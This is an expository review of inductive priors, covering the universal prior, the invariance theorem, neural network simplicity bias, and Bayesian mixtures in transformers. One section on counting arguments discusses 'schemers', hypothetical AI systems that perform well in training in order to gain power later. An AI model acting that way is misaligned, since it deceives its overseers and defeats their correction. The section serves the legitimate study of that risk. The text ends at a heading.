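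Sterkenburg explains that M_U is also a weighted average of hypotheses, in a class so broad that it includes every computable probability distribution. If hypothesis i has weight w(i) and gives x the probability ν_i(x), then for every x:

M_U(x) ≥ w(i) × ν_i(x)

This is the dominance property, which every weighted average of hypotheses has. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the regret bound:

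−log M_U(x) − [−log ν_i(x)] ≤ −log w(i)

This is the first section's limit on the extra logarithmic loss of a weighted average, but here it holds against every computable distribution at once.

These guarantees, like the Bayesian consistency theorem, concern only forecasts, so they cannot justify particular odds between two programs that print the same sequence forever. Under the universal prior, those odds depend only on program length, so a program three bits shorter gets eight times the weight.

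### Two machines that disagree

The length of a program depends on which machine runs it. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let K_U(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c is the length of a program that makes U emulate V. U can produce x by running V's shortest program for x on this emulator. Since c is the same for every x, it becomes negligible per digit as sequences grow longer. But it has no upper limit across all pairs of machines. Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, the difference between two machines can be "literally anything", depending on the choice of machines.

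Poincaré's world illustrates this for equivalent hypotheses. Suppose one program calculates every measurement result from the infinite plane, and another calculates the same results from the shrinking disk. Suppose also that on machine U the shortest plane program has 20 bits and the shortest disk program has 23. (Real programs would be far longer.) Another machine, V, has the disk program built in. If the first digit of its input is 0, V runs the disk program. If the first digit is 1, V runs the remaining digits as U would. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front.

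| Machine | Plane program | Disk program | Prior odds from these programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 bits | 23 bits | 8 to 1 for the plane |
| V | 21 bits | 1 bit | About a million to 1 for the disk |

The theorem holds for this pair. V needs one bit to emulate U, while U needs at least 22 bits to emulate V, because that emulator followed by a 0 is a disk program for U, and every such program has at least 23 bits. V is contrived, but it is as universal as U. A machine contrived in the same way could give "grue" a shorter program than "green".

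Defenders of the universal prior often reply that different priors converge with more data. If a computable process generates the sequence, the forecasts based on U and those based on V both approach the true probabilities, with probability 1. This convergence helps when hypotheses make different predictions, though overcoming prior odds of a million to one takes a likelihood ratio of a million. It doesn't help with the plane and the disk, because they predict the same data. Someone who uses U and someone who uses V could share every measurement forever, and the first would still favour the plane by 8 to 1 while the second favoured the disk by a million to one.

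### Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma

Another difficulty is that no program can calculate the universal prior. The underlying argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt to devise a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between the requirement that a universal method should eventually predict every sequence a program can generate and the requirement that the method should itself be a program.

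Suppose a program P meets both requirements. We can build a sequence by running P at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of 0.5 or less. Since P is a program, a program can also generate this sequence, so P should eventually learn to predict it. But P never gives the next digit a probability above 0.5, so after 1,000 digits its total loss is at least 1,000 bits, while a predictor built for this sequence would have zero loss.

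The universal prior avoids the contradiction because it is not computable. An algorithm can approximate M_U(x) from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever it prints x, but it cannot determine how much weight remains to be added. The forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such numbers, so a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one.

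Defenders reply that computable approximations, such as a version that limits how long each program may run, can still be useful. Sterkenburg reports an objection from the philosopher Sven Neth that this reply conflicts with the one about convergence. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. Approximations based on different machines or time limits can fail on different sequences, so their forecasts are not guaranteed to converge. Defenders can therefore guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering only if they use priors that nobody can calculate.

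One solution would be to allow only approximations that give zero probability to the same events. But this would exclude some computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was attractive because it excluded none. A defender could also say that the approximation is only a tool for estimating the uncomputable prior they really hold. But a person or a machine probably cannot hold a prior that nothing in its reasoning could compute.

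### Whether the universal prior supports Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that simpler hypotheses are preferable. The universal prior favours short programs and provably predicts well, so many of its defenders have used it to justify the maxim. Sterkenburg argues that its predictive success does not depend on favouring short programs. The proofs use only dominance, which comes from giving every hypothesis a positive weight, even if shorter programs don't get more weight.

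He adds that one can define the same class of priors without fair coin tosses. Suppose the machine's input comes from a coin that produces a one nine times in ten. A program of ten ones then has a weight of about 0.35, and a program of ten zeros has a weight of one in ten billion, although both are ten bits long. Across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields the same set of priors as the fair coin. The exact link between length and weight therefore comes from one way of defining the priors, not from the priors themselves.

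The advice to prefer simpler hypotheses is no more informative for learners that people can build. For every computable predictor, there is some scheme for describing data that gives short descriptions to the sequences the predictor assigns high probability. The advice therefore rules out none of these predictors until someone chooses a scheme. Sterkenburg suspects that arguing for a particular scheme amounts to arguing for a particular inductive bias.

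Solomonoff defended the universal prior as a "gold standard" for induction, an ideal that real methods approach as their computing resources grow. People can use ideals of rationality in a similar way without ever meeting them. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits. The ideal therefore gives little guidance about which method to use now, beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

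Some defenders would allow only natural machines, such as those that run ordinary programming languages. This would exclude V and might keep emulators short. But if two natural machines need 1,000 bits to emulate each other, the weights they give to the same hypothesis can still differ by a factor of up to 2^1,000. Defenders also have to define what makes a machine natural. If they measure a machine's simplicity by the length of its description, they have to choose another machine to read that description.

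Defenders can fairly answer that every other prior needs a similar choice. Ebtekar and colleagues' counting example showed that a learner that does not rank rules learns nothing beyond its examples. This is a good argument for having some ranking, but it does not justify favouring another ranking over the one V supplies.

### The subjectivist view

Subjectivists accept that priors have no ultimate justification. Sterkenburg traces their view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It holds that rationality requires degrees of belief to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and to change by Bayes' rule, but does not otherwise constrain where they start. A walker who gave 0.6 to both "locked" and "unlocked" would be incoherent, and would consider it fair to pay 60p for a bet on each that returns £1 if it wins. Exactly one of the bets would win, so the walker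 would pay £1.20 to receive £1. Odds of 9 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 are both coherent, and the subjectivist has no further test for choosing between them.

The main objection to subjectivism is that it permits too much. Someone who thinks the perfect vat is 999 times more probable than the ordinary world can be as coherent as anyone else, and no experience will ever give that person a reason to change. Subjectivists often answer complaints about arbitrary priors by pointing out that people's beliefs will converge as they get more data, but that can't happen here because both hypotheses predict the same data.

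They can still criticise someone whose odds conflict with that person's other judgements. Huemer's argument about vats helps here, even for people who reject the principle of indifference. Someone who agrees that the broad hypotheses start out about even, and that coherent experience would be much rarer in vats than in the ordinary world, cannot consistently favour the vat after adding coherent experience to both hypotheses. Someone who rejects either judgement can still favour the vat.

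Huemer thinks that some probabilities are justified independently of experience. Nobody observes a probability directly, so people have to infer it from what they do observe. But any such inference assumes that the observations support the conclusion, which is another judgement of probability. Unless the chain of judgements is endless or circular, it must end in one that experience does not justify.

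Even if this argument works, it does not settle the odds between equivalent hypotheses. The judgements at the end of the chain could be general principles that subjectivists already accept, such as the axioms of probability. Huemer does not claim that people have an intuition about the prior probability of every proposition, and he admits to having very little idea of that of the ordinary world. He argues only that the ordinary world's prior probability compares well with that of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis.

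Sterkenburg advises finding out what a learner's inductive assumptions are and what kinds of data they suit. The learner's record on similar problems can help with this, but only when the competing hypotheses make different predictions.

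## The prior that training gives a neural network

Someone who trains a neural network normally draws its starting parameters at random. Random parameters make a network compute some functions far more often than others, and these frequencies form a prior, even though nobody has listed hypotheses or given them weights. Researchers have tried to determine by experiment how much of that prior remains after gradient descent has changed the parameters.

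### From random parameters to a prior over functions

One simple network has an input x, which is either 0 or 1, and two parameters, w and b. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, a copy of the input, and the reverse of the input. If w and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, each constant function has a probability of 3/8, while copying and reversing have 1/8 each. The constant functions are more likely because of the network's design. The output for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output for x = 1 depends on the sign of w + b. These two numbers usually have the same sign because both include b.

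The prior over functions extends this to any network:

P(f) = the probability that random parameters make the network compute f

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that maps each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. A function here is a list of outputs for a specified set of inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as one function, even if they work differently inside, so this prior does not assign them separate probabilities.

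Now suppose that the training data consist of a single example, in which input 0 should give output 0. Only "always 0" and "copy the input" fit. Their prior odds are 3 to 1, so Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random parameters over and over and keeping only the draws that fit the example. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the general result, for every function f that fits the training data S, as:

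P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that do not fit get zero.

Because discarding random draws would take far too long, engineers train a network by adjusting a single random draw with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of the examples. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, started from random parameters, ends at f.

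The two probabilities can differ even in the tiny network. When x = 0, w doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent on that example changes only b. If b starts out positive, training lowers it to just below zero and stops, and the output for x = 1 then depends on the sign of w, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If b starts out negative, the network already fits, and it computes "always 0" in three cases out of four. Overall, "always 0" has probability 5/8. If training continued after the network had the right answer, to make it ever more confident, b would keep falling and every run would eventually compute "always 0".

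| How the function is chosen from those that fit | Always 0 | Copy the input |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each function | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random parameters, keeping draws that fit | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Gradient descent, stopped at the first correct answer | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Gradient descent, continued indefinitely | 1 | 0 |

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior for functions of seven inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers between input and output, each with 40 rectified linear units. The researchers drew random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared, without training the network.

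If all the functions had been equally probable, ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same one twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the results closely followed this formula, in which r is a function's rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128)

It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and the rarest less than 1 in 10^40. From this, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of ten billion is too small to measure the frequency of functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

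The common functions were all simple by a measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string of outputs contains a lot of repetition. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The researchers had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the field that also studies the universal prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

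K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound limits how probable a complex function can be. The evidence that a network has an uneven prior comes from the sampling, since the bound does not prove it.

To apply these results to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples roughly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. They described this assumption as informal.

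### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption in a 2020 paper. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They identified each trained network's function by the labels it gave to 100 other images. About 1.3 × 10^30 such functions fit the training data, one for each way of labelling the 100 images.

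The researchers ran SGD from a million random starts, stopping each run when it first classified every training image correctly. Estimating P_B was harder, since a network with random parameters almost never classifies 10,000 images correctly. They therefore used a Gaussian process that matches the behaviour of a random network with infinitely wide layers, and drew a million samples from its posterior.

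The same few tens of functions carried 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the 100 images was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. If every function that fits had equal weight, an error rate this low would be extremely unlikely, because only about one function in 10^25 makes three errors or fewer and more than half make between 47 and 53.

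Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training, and that the choice of optimiser matters less. Some changes to a network's design also changed both probabilities. For example, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, made one particularly accurate function more probable both under random sampling and after training.

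A factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it is large when comparing the odds of two particular functions. For example, random sampling might favour one by 3 to 1 while SGD favours the other. The agreement also covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD treats very inaccurate functions as the Gaussian process does.

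Another way to test the role of SGD is to train networks without it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes earlier experiments with "Guess & Check", which draws random parameters until some fit the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This supports the "volume hypothesis", that training tends to find functions that generalise well because they occupy more of the parameter space.

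These claims differ from an older result about SGD and Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the parameter values it visits approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. But the analysis only describes movement around one optimum, so it does not determine which of a large network's many optima training will reach.

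### Changing the prior and watching the result

The bias towards simple functions was hard to alter in the networks used in the early experiments, so some other property might have been responsible for their good generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by using units that apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. In deep tanh networks, drawing the starting parameters from a wider bell curve weakens the bias towards simplicity. The paper compared networks whose starting parameters were drawn with standard deviations of 1 and 8.

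They returned to functions of seven inputs, with a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. They trained it on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64, starting from 1,000 random settings for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set. For comparison, they also tested a learner that picks one of these functions with equal probability, and it did no better than chance.

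The network with the narrower starting distribution generalised much better when the target was simple. It usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. Averaged over all possible targets, both would do as badly as the learner that weights all functions equally, by the no-free-lunch theorems.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the network with the wider distribution still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and simple functions as a group are about as probable as complex ones as a group. The better network's measured prior was close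 to 2^(−K). If each function's probability were instead 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would be 2^8, or 256, times more probable as a group than functions of complexity 20.

The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. The prediction matched the main pattern in the trained networks across different targets and training set sizes. Widening the starting distribution could also have affected the course of training, but the prediction did not use gradient descent, so the match is good evidence that the prior caused the difference in generalisation.

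Wider starting distributions also made generalisation worse in larger networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These networks were too large for the Bayesian calculation used on the small network, so the argument for them rests on their similarity to it. Mingard and colleagues want to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they allow that training may add useful biases of its own. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from such biases.

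### How much of the starting point survives training

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) examined how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its random starting parameters. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales, with ten random starts at each. They defined initialisation memory as the difference in average test accuracy between the best and the worst scale.

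With plain SGD, small steps and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples at every scale, but their accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The initialisation memory was 26.5 percentage points and stayed about the same when the researchers extended training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000.

Other training methods removed most or all of the difference. Adam, AdamW and Muon, optimisers that rescale each step instead of following the slope of the error directly, reduced it to between 4.0 and 4.7 points. A standard, well-tuned version of SGD reduced it to 0.0 and had the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. That version used larger steps, altered copies of the training images, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters).

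Das and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay with a model that has only two parameters, a and b, and outputs abx. If training takes infinitely small steps without weight decay, a² − b² never changes, so the final parameters depend on the initial ones. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies this difference by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of all the step sizes. About 15% of the difference remains when λt is 0.94, and less than 0.01% remains when λt is 4.7. The image classifiers behaved similarly, with an initialisation memory of 17.4 points at the first value of λt and less than 1 point at the second.

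Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from the accumulated effects of training, not from the prior of the untrained network. Their results show that predicting a trained network from its starting distribution requires knowing how it was trained. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a network's design makes simple functions common. The parameter-function map stays the same throughout training, so even if training erases the effect of the starting scale, the network could still end at a function that occupies a large share of the parameter space.

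The networks in this study also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size. This cancels much of the effect of parameter scale on the function. The 26.5-point difference may therefore come less from different priors over functions than from large parameters slowing down learning. The study covers one kind of network and one set of images, and does not test language models.

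### Estimating the bias that training adds

If training adds an inductive bias, expressing that bias as a penalty would let us compare it with a prior. A regulariser is a term that engineers add to the training error to penalise some parameter settings, such as those with a large sum of squares. When the training error is the negative log-likelihood, minimising the error plus a penalty R is the same as finding the most probable parameters given the data, under a prior proportional to e^(−R). Training can also have the effect of a penalty that nobody added, which researchers call implicit regularisation.

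Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose a way to estimate such a penalty. They treat the trained parameters as minimising the sum of the training error and an unknown regulariser. At a minimum, the slopes of these two terms cancel, so calculating the slope of the training error also gives the slope of the regulariser.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its training error is ½(θ − 10)², and training starts at 0 and stops early at 8. The slope of the error there is −2. A penalty of ½λθ² has a slope of 8λ, which cancels it if λ is 1/4, so minimising the error plus this penalty also gives θ = 8. The penalty 2|θ| gives the same result, because its slope is 2. To distinguish the two penalties, we could change the data so that the best value is 20 and train for the same number of steps. Gradient descent would again cover 80% of the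 distance and stop at 16. Minimising the new error with the squared penalty also gives 16, whereas using the other penalty gives 18.

The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had deliberately added. It also reproduced the known result that stopping gradient descent early acts like a squared penalty. Rudoler's team then used it to estimate the squared penalty implicit in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in deep networks where no exact formula is available.

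The estimates depend on which penalties the researcher considers, just as an estimate of a language model's prior depends on the candidate kernels. Rudoler and colleagues warn that a close match between the slopes does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the original network. To check this, they suggest replacing the feature of interest, such as early stopping, with the estimated penalty and retraining. If this produces the same parameters, the two procedures are equivalent on that training set but may differ on another.

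### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for simple functions does not fully explain why neural networks generalise well. By a theorem of classical learning theory, a function that does well on enough training data will probably do about as well on new data if it comes from a class that is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Large networks do not meet this condition. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training images, and standard networks still learned nearly all of the labels.

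Newer accounts, including that of Mingard and colleagues, therefore appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation. The classical theorem does not, since it applies equally to a small class containing only complicated functions. They also point out that a single function's simplicity, like a program's length, depends on the choice of language. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological principle.

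Valle Pérez and colleagues did use a theorem, known as a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose a learner picks a function at random from the posterior after fitting m training examples perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error rate ε satisfies:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 10,001 examples, two possible labels and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an error rate below 10% if the prior probability of the training labels, P(S), is e^(−1000). If all labellings are equally probable, P(S) is 2^(−10,001) and the bound is about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

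This links a network's prior to its performance, but simplicity does not appear in the formula. A prior that favoured complicated functions would have the same guarantee on data that suited it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about related bounds for compressed networks, which are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. The Boolean experiments show that a network's prior suits simple targets, but they don't explain why so many real tasks resemble those targets.

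Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss some possible answers without endorsing any. The world might be simple, though they consider this too strong a metaphysical assumption to explain much. People might collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns. Or the explanation might differ between domains.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid assuming that the world is simple. They start from the universal prior but give its programs access to everything the learner already knows, such as existing software and stored data. They prove that any other predictor can beat this ideal learner by at most the amount of further information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. The theorem does not need the data to be simple, because on random data every predictor available to the learner does badly.

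The theorem does not show that neural networks come close to this ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues think that advanced AI systems roughly approximate it, citing the Boolean experiments among other evidence. They also cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions that much narrower networks can compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, which makes them somewhat like short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs or what it means for practical training methods. Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method can count as an approximation to the ideal applies here too.

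### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

A dispute about AI safety depends on the difference between how many functions fit the training data and how much weight the prior gives them. According to the forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the general form of a counting argument is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

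Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examines one such argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith supposes that advanced systems will have goals and understand that they are in training. Many long-term goals would then give a system a reason to earn high reward, because doing so would help it gain power. A non-schemer needs a much more specific kind of goal to earn high reward. Since more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, training will probably produce a schemer, according to the argument.

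Carlsmith thinks this strict version is too quick, because SGD may favour one kind of system over the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability until someone explains why training would avoid it. He thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of the counting argument.

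Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument. Among functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalise. By the same reasoning, neural networks should always memorise their examples and fail to generalise, which is false. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in both arguments to a misuse of the principle of indifference.

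The MNIST experiment shows how large this mistake can be. By count, only one function in 10^25 makes three errors or fewer on the 100 test images, but training usually finds functions that accurate. A count leaves out how much of the parameter space each function occupies. If S stands for the training data, the posterior odds under random sampling are:

P_B(schemer | S) / P_B(non-schemer | S) = (ratio of their numbers) × (ratio of their average prior weights)

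Suppose scheming functions outnumber the others by 2^20, or about a million to one, and every function has a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description in bits. If each scheming function takes 20 more bits to describe, the two factors cancel and the odds are even. If the descriptions are equally long, the odds are a million to one for scheming. Nobody has measured the relative number of scheming functions or the difference in description length for the goals of an advanced AI system. Carlsmith also discusses an argument that schemers have an advantage in simplicity because so many goals could lead to scheming, but he finds it less persuasive because the advantage seems small.

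Counting goals can also count the same function several times, since two systems with different goals may produce identical outputs for every input under consideration. The number of ways to implement a function still matters, because each way adds parameter settings to the function's total. Calculating the function's probability also requires knowing how large a region of parameter space each way occupies.

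*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* describes a method for measuring one such region by estimating the probability that random parameters would fall near those of a trained network and behave almost identically. It applies the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model. Researchers could use such estimates to compare two networks they had already trained, but not to add up the weight of all possible schemers, because they would first need examples of every kind.

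Belrose and Pope's parallel argument does not show that schemers are improbable. A defender of the hazy version can say that giving memorisation a substantial probability would have been reasonable before anyone had trained a large network, and that experiments later settled the matter. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also objected that the post's way of counting finite bit strings is not well defined and misses a stronger argument. One could, for example, weight programs by length, as the universal prior does. Functions that memorise random-looking answers need long programs, so they would lose most of their weight, but a schemer might not need a longer program than a non-schemer.

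Evidence that networks generalise well does not settle this either. In the experiments on MNIST and Boolean functions, the test inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, and the researchers could check every answer. A schemer would also do well on inputs like those in training. It would behave differently from a non-schemer when it had an opportunity to gain power, and none of these experiments measured how a network's prior divides its weight between functions that differ only in such situations.

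## Hypothesis weights inside one trained model

The prior over functions affects which single function a training run produces. That function can behave as if it were weighing several hypotheses about the data it receives.

Suppose a network forecasts whether a lamp will flash. One hypothesis gives a flash a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The network's forecast is 0.74. If this is a weighted average, with weight w on the first hypothesis, then:

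0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.74

The network's implicit weight on the first hypothesis is therefore 0.8.

One forecast is weak evidence that the network is mixing hypotheses, because a network that had learned only that the lamp flashes 74% of the time would make the same forecast. The forecast after the next observation can distinguish the two. If the network is mixing hypotheses by Bayes' rule, a flash should raise the weight of the first hypothesis to about 0.97 and the next forecast to 0.88, while the absence of a flash should lower them to about 0.31 and 0.35. A network that had learned only the overall rate would stay at 0.74 either way.

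Hypothesis weights inside a network also differ from probabilities across training runs. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 800 networks that always forecast 0.9 and 200 that always forecast 0.1. The average forecast is again 0.74, but no single network mixes the two forecasts, and none will change its forecast after a flash.

### How training on many tasks produces a mixture

Suppose 80% of the coins in a bag land heads nine times in ten and the other 20% land heads one time in ten. For each training sequence, someone draws a coin, tosses it repeatedly and gives the network only the results. The network predicts each toss, and training reduces its logarithmic loss.

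Forecasts that match the frequencies in the training data have the lowest average loss. About 74% of the sequences begin with heads, and of those, about 88% have heads on the second toss. A network that matches these frequencies will therefore make the same forecasts as a Bayesian who knows what is in the bag, even though its training included no description of the two kinds of coin or of Bayes' rule.

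Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the general formula. If each training sequence comes from an environment ν, drawn with probability w(ν), the best possible forecast of the next symbol is:

ξ(next | past) = Σ w(ν | past) × ν(next | past)

Here w(ν | past) is the weight of ν after updating by Bayes' rule. Each environment's starting weight is its share of the training data. If the bag had held equal numbers of the two coins, the network's first forecast would have been 0.5.

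Ortega and colleagues showed in 2019 that training of this kind leads to Bayesian forecasts. Xie and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2021. In their account, an underlying concept runs through each training document, and the model must infer it to predict the text well. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, the model can infer which task they share. This explains how in-context learning can happen while the parameters stay fixed, because the prompt changes only the hypothesis weights implied by the model's forecasts.

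The formula describes a perfectly trained network, but real training is imperfect. Li and Teng calculated how much error this can add. If a network's expected total loss on the training distribution is η bits above the minimum, its total squared forecasting error in an environment with starting weight w can exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount of order η/w. If η is 0.05, the excess can be about 0.1 when the weight is 1/2 and about 50 when it is 1/1,000. The average excess across environments, weighted by their starting weights, is only of order η.

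The large errors are possible because training rarely penalises them. To prove this, Li and Teng take an opening sequence that one environment always produces but that is very rare in the training data as a whole, and replace the forecasts after it with even odds. This hardly changes the average loss, but it ruins the forecasts in that environment. A network can therefore act like a good Bayesian on common tasks without having sensible weights for rare ones.

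### Comparing networks with exact Bayesian predictors

To test whether networks learn such mixtures, researchers have trained them on artificial data for which they can calculate the right answer. Several of these experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained several kinds of network on 256-digit sequences of zeros and ones. They generated each sequence from a different random rule, under which the chance of each digit depended on a varying number of earlier digits. For these data, an algorithm called Context Tree Weighting calculates the exact Bayesian average over all the rules. In tests on 6,000 sequences, the largest transformer matched this algorithm, as did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

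The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 digits, while the LSTMs did much better. The Bayesian formula is the same after digit 256 as before it, so the transformers had learned a procedure that matched it only over the lengths used in training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs to try to approximate prediction with the universal prior. The networks' loss was below an upper limit the researchers had calculated for the ideal predictor. It was higher on sequences from longer programs, as it would be for a Bayesian mixture that gives longer programs less weight. But nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts, so this is weaker evidence of a mixture than the match with Context Tree Weighting.

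In both experiments, the researchers compared the network with one Bayesian predictor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) needed two such predictors in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one of their tasks, a transformer receives the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Its training data come from a fixed set of urns. The memorising predictor's prior covers only those urns, while the generalising predictor's prior covers every possible mix of colours.

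Suppose training uses two equally common urns, one with 30% red balls and the other with 60%. After one red ball, the memorising predictor gives the second urn a probability of 2/3 and forecasts red with probability 0.5. The generalising predictor, which starts with all proportions equally likely, forecasts red with probability 2/3. If the network forecasts red with probability 0.6, it behaves like a mixture with a weight of 0.4 on the memorising predictor and 0.6 on the generalising one.

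Wurgaft and colleagues used the following formula to predict these weights from the amount of training:

log(weight of memorising / weight of generalising) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C is the penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. C grows with the number of urns, because the memorising predictor has to store them all. C also depends on a parameter β, so the numbers to fit are α, β and γ.

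The formula implies that networks should generalise early in training, when the complexity penalty dominates, and shift towards memorising as evidence accumulates. The networks did this, and the shift took longer when there were more tasks to memorise. The researchers repeated the comparison across 72 sets of conditions and on two other tasks. The mixture explained 97% of the variance in the networks' forecasts for linear regression and matched 92% of their answers in a classification task. Its average rank correlation with their forecasts in the urn task was 0.97.

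In these mixtures, each predictor updates its estimate of the urn's contents as balls appear, but training sets the weights between the two predictors, and these stay fixed within a sequence. The weights also depended on the network's width, with wider networks penalising complexity less and memorising more.

### Evidence against a Bayesian account

Earlier researchers had described the generalising behaviour as non-Bayesian. A Bayesian whose prior matched the training data would consider only the urns in those data, so a network that allows for other urns departs from the best forecasts for its training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this behaviour is Bayesian if the learner's prior also favours simple predictors.

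This reply makes the word "Bayesian" less informative, because we can call many forecasters Bayesian if we can choose the prior afterwards. Wurgaft and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they fitted their three numbers on some combinations of training time and task variety, and the formula then predicted the networks' behaviour on others. However, their analysis covers only sequences from tasks seen in training, and two predictors were enough to explain most of the behaviour in all three settings.

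Other networks don't divide as cleanly into separate strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on a task that it could solve either by using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling answers stored in its parameters. In-context learning appeared, then gave way to a hybrid strategy that drew on both sources, and the strategies shared some circuitry. Hypothesis weights could still be fitted to such a network's forecasts, but they would not correspond to two separate parts of the network.

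### Belief states inside a transformer

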